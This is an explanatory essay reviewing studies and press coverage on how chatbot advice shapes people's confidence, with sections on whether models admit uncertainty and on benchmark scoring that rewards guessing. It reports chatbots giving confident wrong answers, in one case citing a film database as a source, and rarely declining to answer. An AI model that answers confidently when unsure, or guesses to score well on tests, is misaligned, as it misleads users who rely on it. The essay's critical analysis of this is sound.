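AI advice also influences experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists made an estimate on their own, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. The AI's estimate counted for nearly as much in the final figure as the specialist's first estimate, with weights of 0.44 and 0.55. Specialists moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their own better or worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, it made no significant difference whether the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first. Average diagnostic accuracy was 85%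 when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians using their usual resources. The AI scored 90% by itself, so the trial is a better test of how doctors use good advice than of whether they resist bad advice.

Time may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay recommending what a city council should do. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. The essays earned points for valid arguments and careful use of sources, and lost points for errors.

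| When people could use the chatbot | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had 30 minutes tended to write better essays if they began on their own, although none of the differences between individual groups was statistically reliable. Among people who had 10 minutes, those who worked alone first did clearly worse than those who had the chatbot from the start. The chatbot in this experiment appeared to describe the documents accurately, so the scores reflect how well people thought with its help and don't measure how well they resist wrong answers. Still, the scores suggest that thinking first helps only when there is enough time to do it properly. Caswell set herself no deadline, but people who ask a chatbot something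 during the working day often have one.

### Does it help to check?

Caswell's other idea was to verify what ChatGPT told her. Some researchers have tried to encourage this by asking people a few questions before they settle on an answer. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested 342 students in China on 24 problems in reasoning, reading data and judging whether claims were credible. After everyone had given a first answer, one group answered again without help, while the other two discussed each problem with ChatGPT, which was right about two thirds of the time. Before giving a final answer, one of the ChatGPT groups also had to state their own reason for it, identify which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence, and say what would make them reject its advice.

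When ChatGPT was wrong, students who simply consulted it ended up with its answer 62% of the time, even though they had all guessed first. Those who answered the three extra questions did so 40% of the time. They also spent about 18 seconds longer on each problem and were somewhat less confident in the end, at 72 out of 100 compared with 76.

This looks like a large benefit for little effort, but Ren counted a student as accepting wrong advice whenever the final answer matched it, even if the student had made the same mistake before asking. The published averages also don't fit together. For every 100 problems in the group without the extra questions, ChatGPT got about 66 right, and students gave the same answer as ChatGPT on about 21 of the 34 it got wrong. They could therefore have been right on at most 13 of those 34. To reach their reported accuracy of 72%, they must also have matched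 at least 59 of ChatGPT's right answers, for a total of about 80 matches. Ren reports that their answers matched ChatGPT's only 59% of the time. The figures for the other ChatGPT group have the same problem. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Simpler reminders have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which some participants were warned that the AI could be wrong. In the first two, the warning reduced the number of errors they copied. In the third, people followed the AI's wrong suggestions despite the warning, but were less likely to repeat its mistakes when they later worked alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a test of three other measures with 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words generated with low confidence, and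 advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in some situations, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that the features that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. Users may well turn such features off if they can.

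There is better evidence for the last step of Caswell's test, finding out the right answer. Jones and colleagues compared people who learned the correct answer after each conversation with people who didn't. In their summary of the experiments, they report that people who got this feedback followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the accurate AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so they hadn't learned to tell the two apart. Feedback didn't fully protect people, though. In the first experiment, students saw the AI get four questions in a row wrong, and it still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth, where they were least sure of themselves.

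Caswell got this feedback by looking up every answer. Outside a test, people have to decide when to check, and the right answer may take months to emerge or never become clear. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to find information, found that over-reliance persisted even when people had tools to check the answers. Although 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, some accepted answers without checking them, and some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again.

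## Digital Trends and the claim that chatbots rarely admit uncertainty

Digital Trends, a consumer technology site, reported the study on 28 July 2026, nine days after the first articles. In *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence*, Priyadarshini (2026) wrote that incorrect AI advice made people less accurate but "dramatically more confident", and that they almost never admitted uncertainty. This summary specified that the advice was incorrect, whereas The Next Web's headline had blamed AI advice in general.

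"False confidence" is a fair description. In Study 2 without stakes, people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by 2 points when they worked alone and by 66 points with AI. With money at stake, the gaps were 4 and 56 points. These gaps are a better measure of the problem than "twice as confident", since doubled confidence is fine if accuracy doubles too.

The last part of the sentence is slightly overstated, because the researchers counted even a tentative guess as an answer. People who rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 were also admitting some doubt.

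Other reports put part of the blame on how chatbots talk. The Next Web had ended its report by claiming that AI products are designed never to say "I don't know", and that their users are learning to do the same. Caswell wrote in *I put ChatGPT to the test after a new study*, for Tom's Guide, that ChatGPT never sounds unsure. She conceded that it uses phrases like "I believe" and "it's likely", but still found the overall reply convincing.

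These remarks conflate two ideas that need different evidence. The first is that chatbots seldom decline to answer, and the second is that their confident tone is what makes users overconfident. A chatbot could answer every question in hesitant language, and a user could become overconfident just from seeing an answer, however it is worded.

### Do chatbots ever say "I don't know"?

A claim that chatbots never admit uncertainty is easy to disprove. In the study's supplementary sample replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to name a single animal for the pirate ship and offered to look up a particular album. A blogger at Birchtree, replying to The Next Web in *Validate those AI answers, people*, wrote that models now acknowledge gaps in their knowledge more than they used to.

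But the same replies show why people make the complaint. None of the three leading models correctly identified what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and none admitted to not knowing. GPT-5.5 answered that she delivers pizzas on a scooter. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered that she has no car and takes the bus. Claude named a 2016 Toyota Auris hybrid and cited an online database of cars in films, including the four-star rating it gave the car's role. This is one question with one reply from each model, but it is the only one of the six that all three got wrong.

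Marcoccia and colleagues make the same claim in their introduction, where they call language models "notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty" and cite two news articles, from 2024 and 2025. The 2024 article, published in Nature under the headline *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*, is too old to be evidence about the chatbots people were using in July 2026.

They also claim that a language model can't suspend judgment at all, citing two sources. One is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a Nature paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It is an awkward source for the claim because Kalai and colleagues describe a model, GPT-5-mini, that often declines to answer, and they argue that confident errors come from how developers train and test models, not from an inherent defect.

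### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text. Even if every sentence in the collection were true, the model would still make things up about facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. In a simplified setting, they prove that a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear over and over.

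The more general proof compares writing with judging. Suppose someone takes a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, and sorts it using the probabilities that the model assigns. Any statement above a fixed cutoff goes in the "valid" pile. The model's error rate when it writes then has a lower limit that depends on the error rate of this sorting:

writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − V/E − δ

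Here V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model could plausibly produce. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to statements above the cutoff, and it should be small after pretraining. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.003. If the sorting goes wrong 30% of the time, the model will write a wrong date at least about 60% of the time.

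The film questions fit this account well, because such minor visual details rarely appear in online text.

These errors are avoidable, since a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never make one. After pretraining, developers can also train a model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues think the main obstacle is how models are scored. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

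In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can answer the same 60 correctly. Model A guesses on the other 40 and gets one in five right, which adds 8 correct answers and 32 errors. Model B declines to answer any of the 40.

| Scoring rule | Model A (guesses) | Model B (declines) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for errors | 68 | 60 |
| Lose 1 point per error | 36 | 60 |
| Lose 3 points per error | −28 | 60 |

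Model A looks better on the usual scoring, although almost a third of the answers it gives are false. If the penalty for an error is *L* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With no penalty that threshold is zero, so a model should guess every time. A penalty of 1 raises it to 50% and a penalty of 3 to 75%. Model A's guesses are right 20% of the time, so they lower its expected score once the penalty exceeds a quarter of a point.

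Something similar happens with real models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a company that chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the remedy.

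Training may also make chatbots less likely to admit uncertainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate replies during training often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and models learn to produce what raters like. The paper also lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

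The incentive is real, but it's harder to know how much of chatbots' behaviour it explains. In the experiment with four models, declining to answer lowered the models' accuracy, but this doesn't show that any company has rejected a more cautious model for that reason.

The proposed solution is to state the scoring rule next to each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when errors are heavily penalized. Marcoccia and colleagues did almost exactly this with people, using a payment rule that set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. Participants with AI still answered more than nine in ten questions.

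Those participants may have been following the rule correctly. In Study 2 their average confidence was well above 50%, the level at which answering becomes worth the risk, so their mistake was believing the advice. People without AI were less consistent. Their average confidence was below 50%, which suggests that many of their answers weren't worth the risk, but they declined only about a fifth of the questions.

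### How often current models decline

The most detailed recent measurement comes from Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, a preprint released in November. They tested five models that anyone can download: two versions of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. Each model answered 142 factual questions in two forms. One form was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of. The other left out the key detail, for example by replacing Geronimo's name with "this chief", so the sensible response was to ask which chief was meant.

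| Form of the question | Right | Wrong | Declined or asked for the missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% |
| Key detail removed | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

When a question lacked the context needed to tell what it meant, about a third of the models' responses were requests for clarification. The other 471 gave an answer based on an assumed meaning, and only 27 of those mentioned the assumption or the missing context.

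Fourteen of the questions were faulty because they referred to answer options that the researchers hadn't included. The other 128 are the better test of whether a model will admit that it doesn't know something. On those, the five models together declined to answer at most 3 times in 640 attempts, even though about a third of their answers were wrong.

The chatbots didn't often warn readers in other ways either. Sadi and colleagues sorted the wording of each answer into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified (which included any plain statement) and assertive ("definitely"). Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

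Hedging was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Someone given a random wrong answer and a random right answer could tell which was which from the wording 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sadi and colleagues didn't test any of the big commercial chatbots, so these figures probably don't carry over to them exactly. They also used the lowest reasoning settings available and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats. Some of the questions came from a test designed to catch models repeating popular misconceptions.

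Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong, against their own written rules, and the team had to relabel 247 replies before the analysis. The initial scoring had repeated the problem the team set out to study, which is that models get no credit for admitting a gap.

The website Live in the Future reported results for a commercial model, GPT-5.5, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When OpenAI released the model in April 2026, it answered 57% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly, a record at the time, but had a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would have got 57 right and about 38 wrong, and declined about 5.

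So the same model could do well on the film questions and still judge its own limits poorly. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) similarly said in May that AI tools may be making fewer errors, but that the remaining ones come in polished, very confident language.

How well a chatbot judges its own accuracy also depends on the question. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary of research from 2025, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer said that a chatbot asked for London's population would look it up and answer with justified confidence. His team found overconfidence by asking questions that a search couldn't answer, such as who would win the next Academy Awards or what a hand-drawn picture was meant to show.

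The Next Web's claim would be accurate if it said "rarely" instead of "never". Models can decline to answer, and some do so much more than others, but the 2026 models that were tested usually answered when they should have declined.

### How the film advice sounded

The recorded replies from Step 3.5 Flash are one or two sentences each. They usually restate the question with the answer filled in, then add a supporting detail. In these replies, Asenath's monkey is "a female capuchin monkey that she keeps as a companion", the Fiat 500 is a 2007 model that reflects Monica's practical and resourceful nature, and the crocodile on the pirate ship suits the film's Egyptian setting. Another reply gives Agatha a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck, but in the film it is on her face and shaped like Mexico.

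No reply includes "I think", "probably" or "I'm not sure". A few use softer words, but these are about the film and not about the model's knowledge. For instance, the figurehead is "typically" a wolf, and Agatha's hair is "often" parted in the centre. No reply uses a word as strong as "definitely" either. On the scale Sadi and colleagues used, all eighteen replies would fall in the middle category, with the plain statements. "Hyper-confident", the phrase Axios used for chatbots in general, would exaggerate how these replies sound.

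The researchers partly caused this. Their software instructed the model to answer briefly, which left less room to express uncertainty.

The best clue that the advice was unreliable was that the three replies to each question all contradict one another, but each participant saw only one of them. Someone who had read that Asenath kept a monkey, and then that she kept a falcon, would have had good reason to stop and think. Kalai and colleagues tried a remedy of declining to answer when two answers disagree. If the recorded replies are typical of what the model produced, this would have replaced every one of these suggestions with "I don't know", including the green turtle, the only one that was right.

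The July experiments can't show what effect the chatbot's confident tone had, because every reply was equally confident. Caswell assumed the effect was large. She defined automation bias as trusting a computer's recommendations "simply because they're presented confidently", but people can also over-rely on a machine that has no tone, such as a warning light. To test the effect of tone, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the same wrong answers with a hedge in front, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be a monkey."

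### Do hedged answers help?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind, which Sadi and colleagues cite as evidence that users rely on the confidence a model expresses. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies included a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer, though still some, of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

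So wording can change what people do, and in that case it lowered their trust and improved their decisions. UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) describes related experiments led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers. When people read a model's normal explanations, they overestimated how often its answers were correct. Their estimates were more accurate when the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the model's confidence, as measured from its internal probabilities.

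Steyvers distinguishes two problems. The "calibration gap" is the difference between how reliable people think the answers are and how confident the model is in them. The "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The rewritten explanations narrowed both gaps. A general warning that AI makes mistakes might narrow the calibration gap, but people need to know which answers to doubt to narrow the discrimination gap.

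Steyvers' team also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. This could explain the July results, and it has little to do with tone. The capuchin monkey and the 2007 Fiat may have been convincing because they were specific, and a hedge might not have cancelled that out.

The experiments UC Irvine describes measured what people thought of the AI's answers. They did not test whether people would then say "I don't know" themselves, which was the subject of the July study.

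More caution isn't always better, however. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research in which people answered either/or questions, saw an AI's advice and stated confidence, and could then change their answers. When the researchers made the AI exaggerate its confidence, people got more questions right. The AI was better than they were at these tasks, but they ignored too much of its good advice when it stated its confidence accurately. The exaggeration occasionally led them into errors, but it helped more often than it hurt.

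These results are consistent if the effect of a hedge depends on how good the advice is. A hedge makes people rely on an answer less, which helps those who would do better without it and hurts those who wouldn't. In tests by Sadi and colleagues, 36% of hedged answers were right, compared with 60% of unhedged ones. Someone with a 50% chance of being right alone would do better to ignore the hedged answers. But the July participants were right only 27.5% of the time without AI, and someone with those odds would do better to follow even the hedged answers than to guess, though the hedge would still be a reason to check them.

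For the same reason, adding hedges to the July advice would be a misleading test. Almost all of the advice was wrong, so anything that persuaded people to ignore it would have raised their scores, even a chatbot that expressed doubt about everything. A fair test would need to mix right and wrong advice and count how often people rejected each.

People also judge AI advice by more than its tone. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people weighed how accurate they thought a system was against how much they trusted themselves. They relied on AI more when they saw it as accurate, especially on subjects they knew little about. Because few people know much about Asenath's pet, many participants might have accepted even a hesitant suggestion.

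Another possible explanation is that people don't get the signals a human adviser would give. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports on a study that suggested people overrate AI because it shows no emotion and gives no visible cues. A friend who was making up an answer about a cartoon turtle might hesitate or look embarrassed. If this explanation is right, people could overrate a chatbot's answer even when its wording isn't especially confident, because text on a screen leaves out those cues.

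AI advice doesn't always make people more confident. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes a 440-person experiment published in August in the journal Decision Support Systems. When advice presented as coming from an AI disagreed with people's own judgments, their confidence tended to fall, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice. The July study found the opposite. The difference may be that people in the August experiment had a judgment of their own for the AI to contradict, while many of the July participants had probably never thought about the turtle.

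## From film questions to health and career advice

The July study asked about film details, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, but many people ask chatbots about things that matter more to them. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information. If AI makes people as sure of wrong answers about their symptoms or their jobs as it did about films, the problem is much bigger than the study's questions suggest.

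Some coverage took this for granted. beSpacific's *How AI makes people confidently wrong*, a repost from the newsletter Machine Society, presented the study as revealing the mechanism behind a "workplace pandemic" of overconfident, underqualified people. The participants answered a film quiz, and nobody tested how well they did their jobs. The newsletter also reported that the accuracy of people using AI "drops by one-third", when it dropped by two thirds. The mechanism, in which a fluent answer replaces checking, is only one of the explanations the paper considers.

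### Why the authors expect the effect elsewhere

Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect in other topics, because their explanation depends on a fluent answer being available, not on what the answer is about. They also point out that the effect held for both famous and obscure films.

The range of films is weaker evidence than it seems because all six questions ask for a small visual detail that participants had little reason to remember. The answers don't depend on who is asking, and no one would act on them.

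Whether the effect varies by subject depends on which of the paper's explanations is right. If having any answer on the screen makes it easier to commit to one, people should be as quick to commit to an answer about health as to one about films. The same is true if fluent text suppresses doubt, since chatbots write equally smoothly on both subjects. But if people stopped saying "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, the effect should be stronger on subjects where they trust it more.

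The paper acknowledges that the study didn't test mistakes with real-world consequences, which ought to make people more careful. Under the July study's payment rule, answering was worthwhile for anyone more than 50% sure, but that threshold rises as the loss from a mistake grows. Participants with access to AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Someone that sure should stop answering once a mistake loses about three times what a right answer gains, and for many medical decisions the harm from a mistake is far larger than that relative to the benefit of being right.

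So people could be just as overconfident about their health as they were about films and still decide to see a doctor, but it is uncertain whether they would. Small payments made people with AI only slightly more willing to decline, and nobody knows how much more willing a serious risk would make them.

The payment rule also set no penalty for answering "I don't know." Someone who doesn't know what a symptom means may see a doctor, look for better information or do nothing, and doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice.

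### How a health question differs

Participants in the July study were answering someone else's questions. A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom has usually realised that they don't know what it means. They can still be too quick to treat the reply as settling the matter, but that isn't quite what the researchers measured. A closer equivalent to their measure would be the share of people who would still want to ask someone else after reading the reply.

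Health questions are also harder to answer from their wording alone. In an article from Duke University School of Medicine, a doctor named Ali said that doctors "read between the lines" to work out what a patient really wants to know, and that they are trained to ask about the wider context. Ali said language models don't redirect people in that way. Unlike the colour of a football kit, a safe dose of a painkiller can depend on a person's age, kidneys and other medicines, so a chatbot's reply could be true in general but wrong for the person reading it.

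Some health questions have no settled answer. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, gave the examples of whether magnesium helps people sleep and whether to take a probiotic after antibiotics. He argued that most everyday questions like these have much less evidence behind them than the safety of vaccines does, yet AI "almost never" replies that "we don't know". McNeil founded Metafact because online searches left people to weigh health evidence for themselves, so he stands to gain if the alternatives fall short.

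His point still shows a gap in the July study's design. Every film question had an answer, so "I don't know" meant only that the participant couldn't supply it. When the research is inconclusive, "I don't know" is the most accurate answer available. If people stopped giving that answer, the harm would be greater than in the quiz, where declining could never count as correct.

McNeil also said that a search left people to weigh up a list of links, whereas a chatbot gives them one detailed answer written for their situation, which nobody challenges because nobody else sees it. Marcoccia and colleagues similarly argue that overconfidence may be a greater risk with AI than with search, because a search can turn up sources that disagree and give people a reason to pause. They didn't test this.

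### How often the advice is wrong

The film advice was almost always wrong, but chatbots do considerably better on health. For a study in BMJ Open, the researcher Nicholas Tiller asked five chatbots 250 health questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that just over half of the responses were correct and that Tiller considered one in five of the wrong ones dangerous, which works out to roughly one in ten of all responses.

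A person who copied every answer in Tiller's test would have been right about half the time, compared with at most 11% for someone who copied the film advice. The fall in accuracy in the July study therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of health advice. But following the film advice could cost someone 10 cents at most, while Tiller thought that following the dangerous answers would more than likely hurt somebody.

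His test covers only the chatbots' answers, so it doesn't show how many people would have believed the wrong ones or acted on them. To learn that, researchers have to study people using chatbots.

### When the public asked about symptoms

In an experiment published in Nature Medicine in 2026, researchers gave about 1,300 people written medical scenarios, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them what condition might be responsible and what the person in the scenario should do. Some participants were randomly given a chatbot to consult, and a control group could use any other source they liked.

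The people using chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, according to the passage Marcus quotes in *Please don’t trust your chatbot for medical advice*. The chatbots identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly.

Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute, who led the study, said in AM 920 The Answer's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* that things "fell apart" in the interaction with real participants. People often left out information the chatbot needed, and the chatbots often replied with a mixture of good and bad information that people had trouble telling apart. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers described testing how well chatbots help the public with common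 health problems. The article's introduction warns that a chatbot might be able to identify what is wrong with people and still leave them no closer to the answer.

This is almost the reverse of what happened in July.

| | July film experiments, no stakes | Nature Medicine experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI was right by itself | 6% to 11% | about 95%, given the full scenario |
| How often people using it were right | 7% to 11% | under 34.5% |
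| Compared with people without it | much worse | no better |

The film participants roughly matched their AI, while the medical participants scored far below what their chatbots could do. This is partly because participants in the July study didn't converse with the AI. The survey software supplied the question, so they didn't have to describe anything or decide what to ask, and the reply contained a single suggestion. The July experiments tested only the last step of consulting an AI, which is deciding what to do with its answer. In the medical experiment, much had already gone wrong before participants reached that step.

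Mahdi's finding that people struggled to separate good information from bad concerns that last step and fits the July results. But the headline figure can't show how much of the failure this difficulty caused. Someone who named the wrong condition may have trusted a bad suggestion, ignored a good one or never received one. The figure measures whether people were right, so it also can't show whether they became less willing to say they didn't know.

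The team ran the experiment in 2024, with chatbots much weaker than the ones people were using by the time of the July study. More medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the chatbots already did well when they had the facts, but better questioning might have. Robert Wachter, an expert on medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, told AM 920 The Answer that chatbots still had room to improve at asking follow-up questions and drawing out key details, as a doctor does.

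Wachter also defended using chatbots as they are. "The alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it", he told PBS. This is a fair objection to counting every lost "I don't know" as a harm. A patient who can't get an appointment may be better off consulting a chatbot that is usually right than admitting ignorance. But the Nature Medicine result counts against the more hopeful version of his argument, because people who used their own methods did at least as well as those with a chatbot.

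### Do people trust AI less when it matters?

If trust explains the July results, people might be more wary of AI advice about their health. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies of decisions about health care and finances. In the first, participants strongly preferred human experts' advice to AI advice, and the preference seemed stronger for health. They were also more likely to follow a human expert's recommendation on health than on finance.

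However, the researchers defined AI for participants as an advanced computer system that analyses large amounts of data, which is unlike a chatbot that replies in friendly prose. The participants were also comparing AI with a human expert, whereas the people in the July study had no expert to turn to. Most people who ask a chatbot a question late at night don't have one either.

People may also use AI without trusting it much. *Consumers turn to AI in UK’s information vacuum* (2025) reports a poll of 2,257 adults in the UK and Ireland that Censuswide conducted for IBM in September 2025. The main reasons for using AI to help with decisions were convenience and speed, but most respondents were not confident making a decision on AI input alone. IBM sells AI to businesses, but this result is unfavourable to its products.

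However, TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* reported in August 2026 that 64% of people in a later survey by Use.AI felt confident challenging professional advice after checking it with AI. Respondents over 45 were less likely to question a professional.

The two surveys may not conflict. The first was about relying on AI alone, and the second was about using it to check what a professional had already said. People may also be wary of AI in general but find a particular answer convincing once they have read it. That would resemble the July results, where the effect appeared in people who had seen a specific suggestion. But both surveys recorded only how people said they felt. Neither compared those feelings with whether the AI was right, which matters because challenging a doctor is sensible if the doctor has made a mistake.

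### Decisions at work

Research on work gives the July finding some support. Business Report's *Why ‘cognitive surrender’ may be AI’s biggest workplace risk*, which summarises a Washington Post article, describes consultants who completed more tasks, worked faster and produced better work with AI when the tasks suited it. On tasks beyond AI's abilities, people who relied on it were more likely to make mistakes and often accepted its answers without enough scrutiny. The film quiz in the July study was an extreme example of a task beyond AI's abilities.

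Other experiments found the opposite mistake, with people relying too little on AI. The Journal of Management Studies published a summary of research in which people made a prediction, saw an AI's and could then revise their own. They stayed too close to their first estimates, and those who moved further towards the AI's prediction made smaller errors. Extra data made people rely more on the AI only if the data agreed with it. When the two conflicted, people lost confidence and went back to their intuition. They stuck to their own estimates slightly more when the advice came from a human.

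Radiologists behaved similarly in an experiment that a researcher described in an interview with MIT IDE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's initiative on the digital economy. More than 225 radiologists used an AI tool trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. They gave its findings too little weight, even though the tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them. The researcher attributed this almost entirely to neglect of the AI. Radiologists spend many years learning how far to trust their own reading of an X-ray, but they had no such experience with the tool.

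As in the August experiment that Salvador described, these people already had views, which is probably the main difference from July. Those making predictions could also move partway towards the AI's answer, which isn't possible when the choice is between a cat and a monkey. If prior views explain the contrast, the July effect should be strongest among people who know least about the subject, such as a new employee asking about tax rules or a patient reading about an unfamiliar disease. An experienced worker might be more likely to ignore good advice.

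Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rely less on automated aids when they have to answer for their own accuracy. Employees often have to justify decisions to a manager or client, so the effect may be weaker in some jobs than in the film quiz, where participants were anonymous. This reason doesn't apply to private conversations about health, which have no audience.

IBM's *Artificial intelligence press releases* include a global survey from 21 September 2026 in which 60% of employees feared that AI was eroding their skills. They most often named critical thinking as the skill in decline. The July study can't confirm that fear because it tested people only once and did not measure their skills.

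### Career advice

Career advice is further from the film quiz than health advice is. Whether to leave a job or retrain depends on what a person wants, so researchers couldn't score the decision against an answer key as they could a film question. Even years later, someone who turned down an offer can't know how it would have gone. Researchers could score the factual parts of the advice, such as the usual salary in a profession or the qualifications it requires, and a confident error there could do the same damage as in the July study.

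Experiments on open tasks are possible, though. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports two studies, with 200 and 300 participants, in which people wrote plans for events. In the first, they could ask an AI for advice, and in the second, the researchers decided at random who received it. Participants could use or ignore the advice, and the researchers tracked their confidence in themselves and in the AI. An event plan has no single correct version, so the task is closer to career advice than a film question is, although a disappointing event is much easier to recover from than a bad career move.

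With open questions, it also matters which part of the thinking people hand over. Marcoccia and colleagues use the philosopher Roberto Casati's distinction between tools that take over a mental task and tools that support it. Someone with a job offer can ask a chatbot for the offer's drawbacks and then weigh them to make the decision, or can hand over the decision by asking whether to accept and doing what the reply suggests. The film questions left little room for using AI as support, because each called for a single fact and the AI supplied one. An experiment on career advice could allow both uses, and ask people afterwards whether they were ready to decide or wanted to talk to someone first.

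## Coverage outside the English-language technology press

Within three days of the first English reports, outlets had covered the study in Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Italian and Hungarian. Most of these reports repeated the few percentages that The Next Web had combined from different experiments. They differed more in how they explained the method and what they added.

### The first day

RedUSERS's *Con las IA es más difícil decir “no lo se”* (2026), published in Argentina on 20 July, is one of the more careful short reports. It mentions the five experiments and explains that the researchers picked topics on which AI would give bad advice. It correctly gives 44% and 3% as shares of "occasions", while others gave them as shares of people. The word "study" links to the preprint, but the article doesn't mention that no journal has reviewed it.

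The RedUSERS article, however, does not mention that the questions were about films. It refers only to "difficult questions", so readers could assume that the fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% concerned medicine or law. It attributes the study to "a group of Italian researchers", without naming them, although Marcoccia works in Paris. It ends by recommending education about AI and warning that companies' interests may conflict with the critical attitude society needs.

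The same day, Hi-News.ru's *ИИ дает быстрый ответ, но забирает у нас одну важную привычку* (2026) told Russian readers that AI "gives a quick answer but takes away one important habit". It explained well why the researchers chose a weak model, but never named it. The words "weak language model" link to an older article about the surprising abilities of GPT-4, so readers who clicked could think the researchers had used GPT-4.

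Hi-News.ru also embellished. A caption warns that talking to chatbots can turn people into "overconfident little fools", and the article describes a "cognitive surrender syndrome" with a list of signs, as if Shaw and Nave had identified an illness. It expands Capraro's remark about the limits of our knowledge into a statement about "any intellectual process" and the starting point of real learning. It also calls the drop to 3% the main surprise for Marcoccia and colleagues. They may not have expected such a large drop, but they did expect a drop, since the one-tailed test they used in Study 1a makes sense only for an effect predicted in advance.

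Hi-News.ru improved on its source in one respect, by changing "never" to "almost never" in The Next Web's claim about how often AI products admit ignorance.

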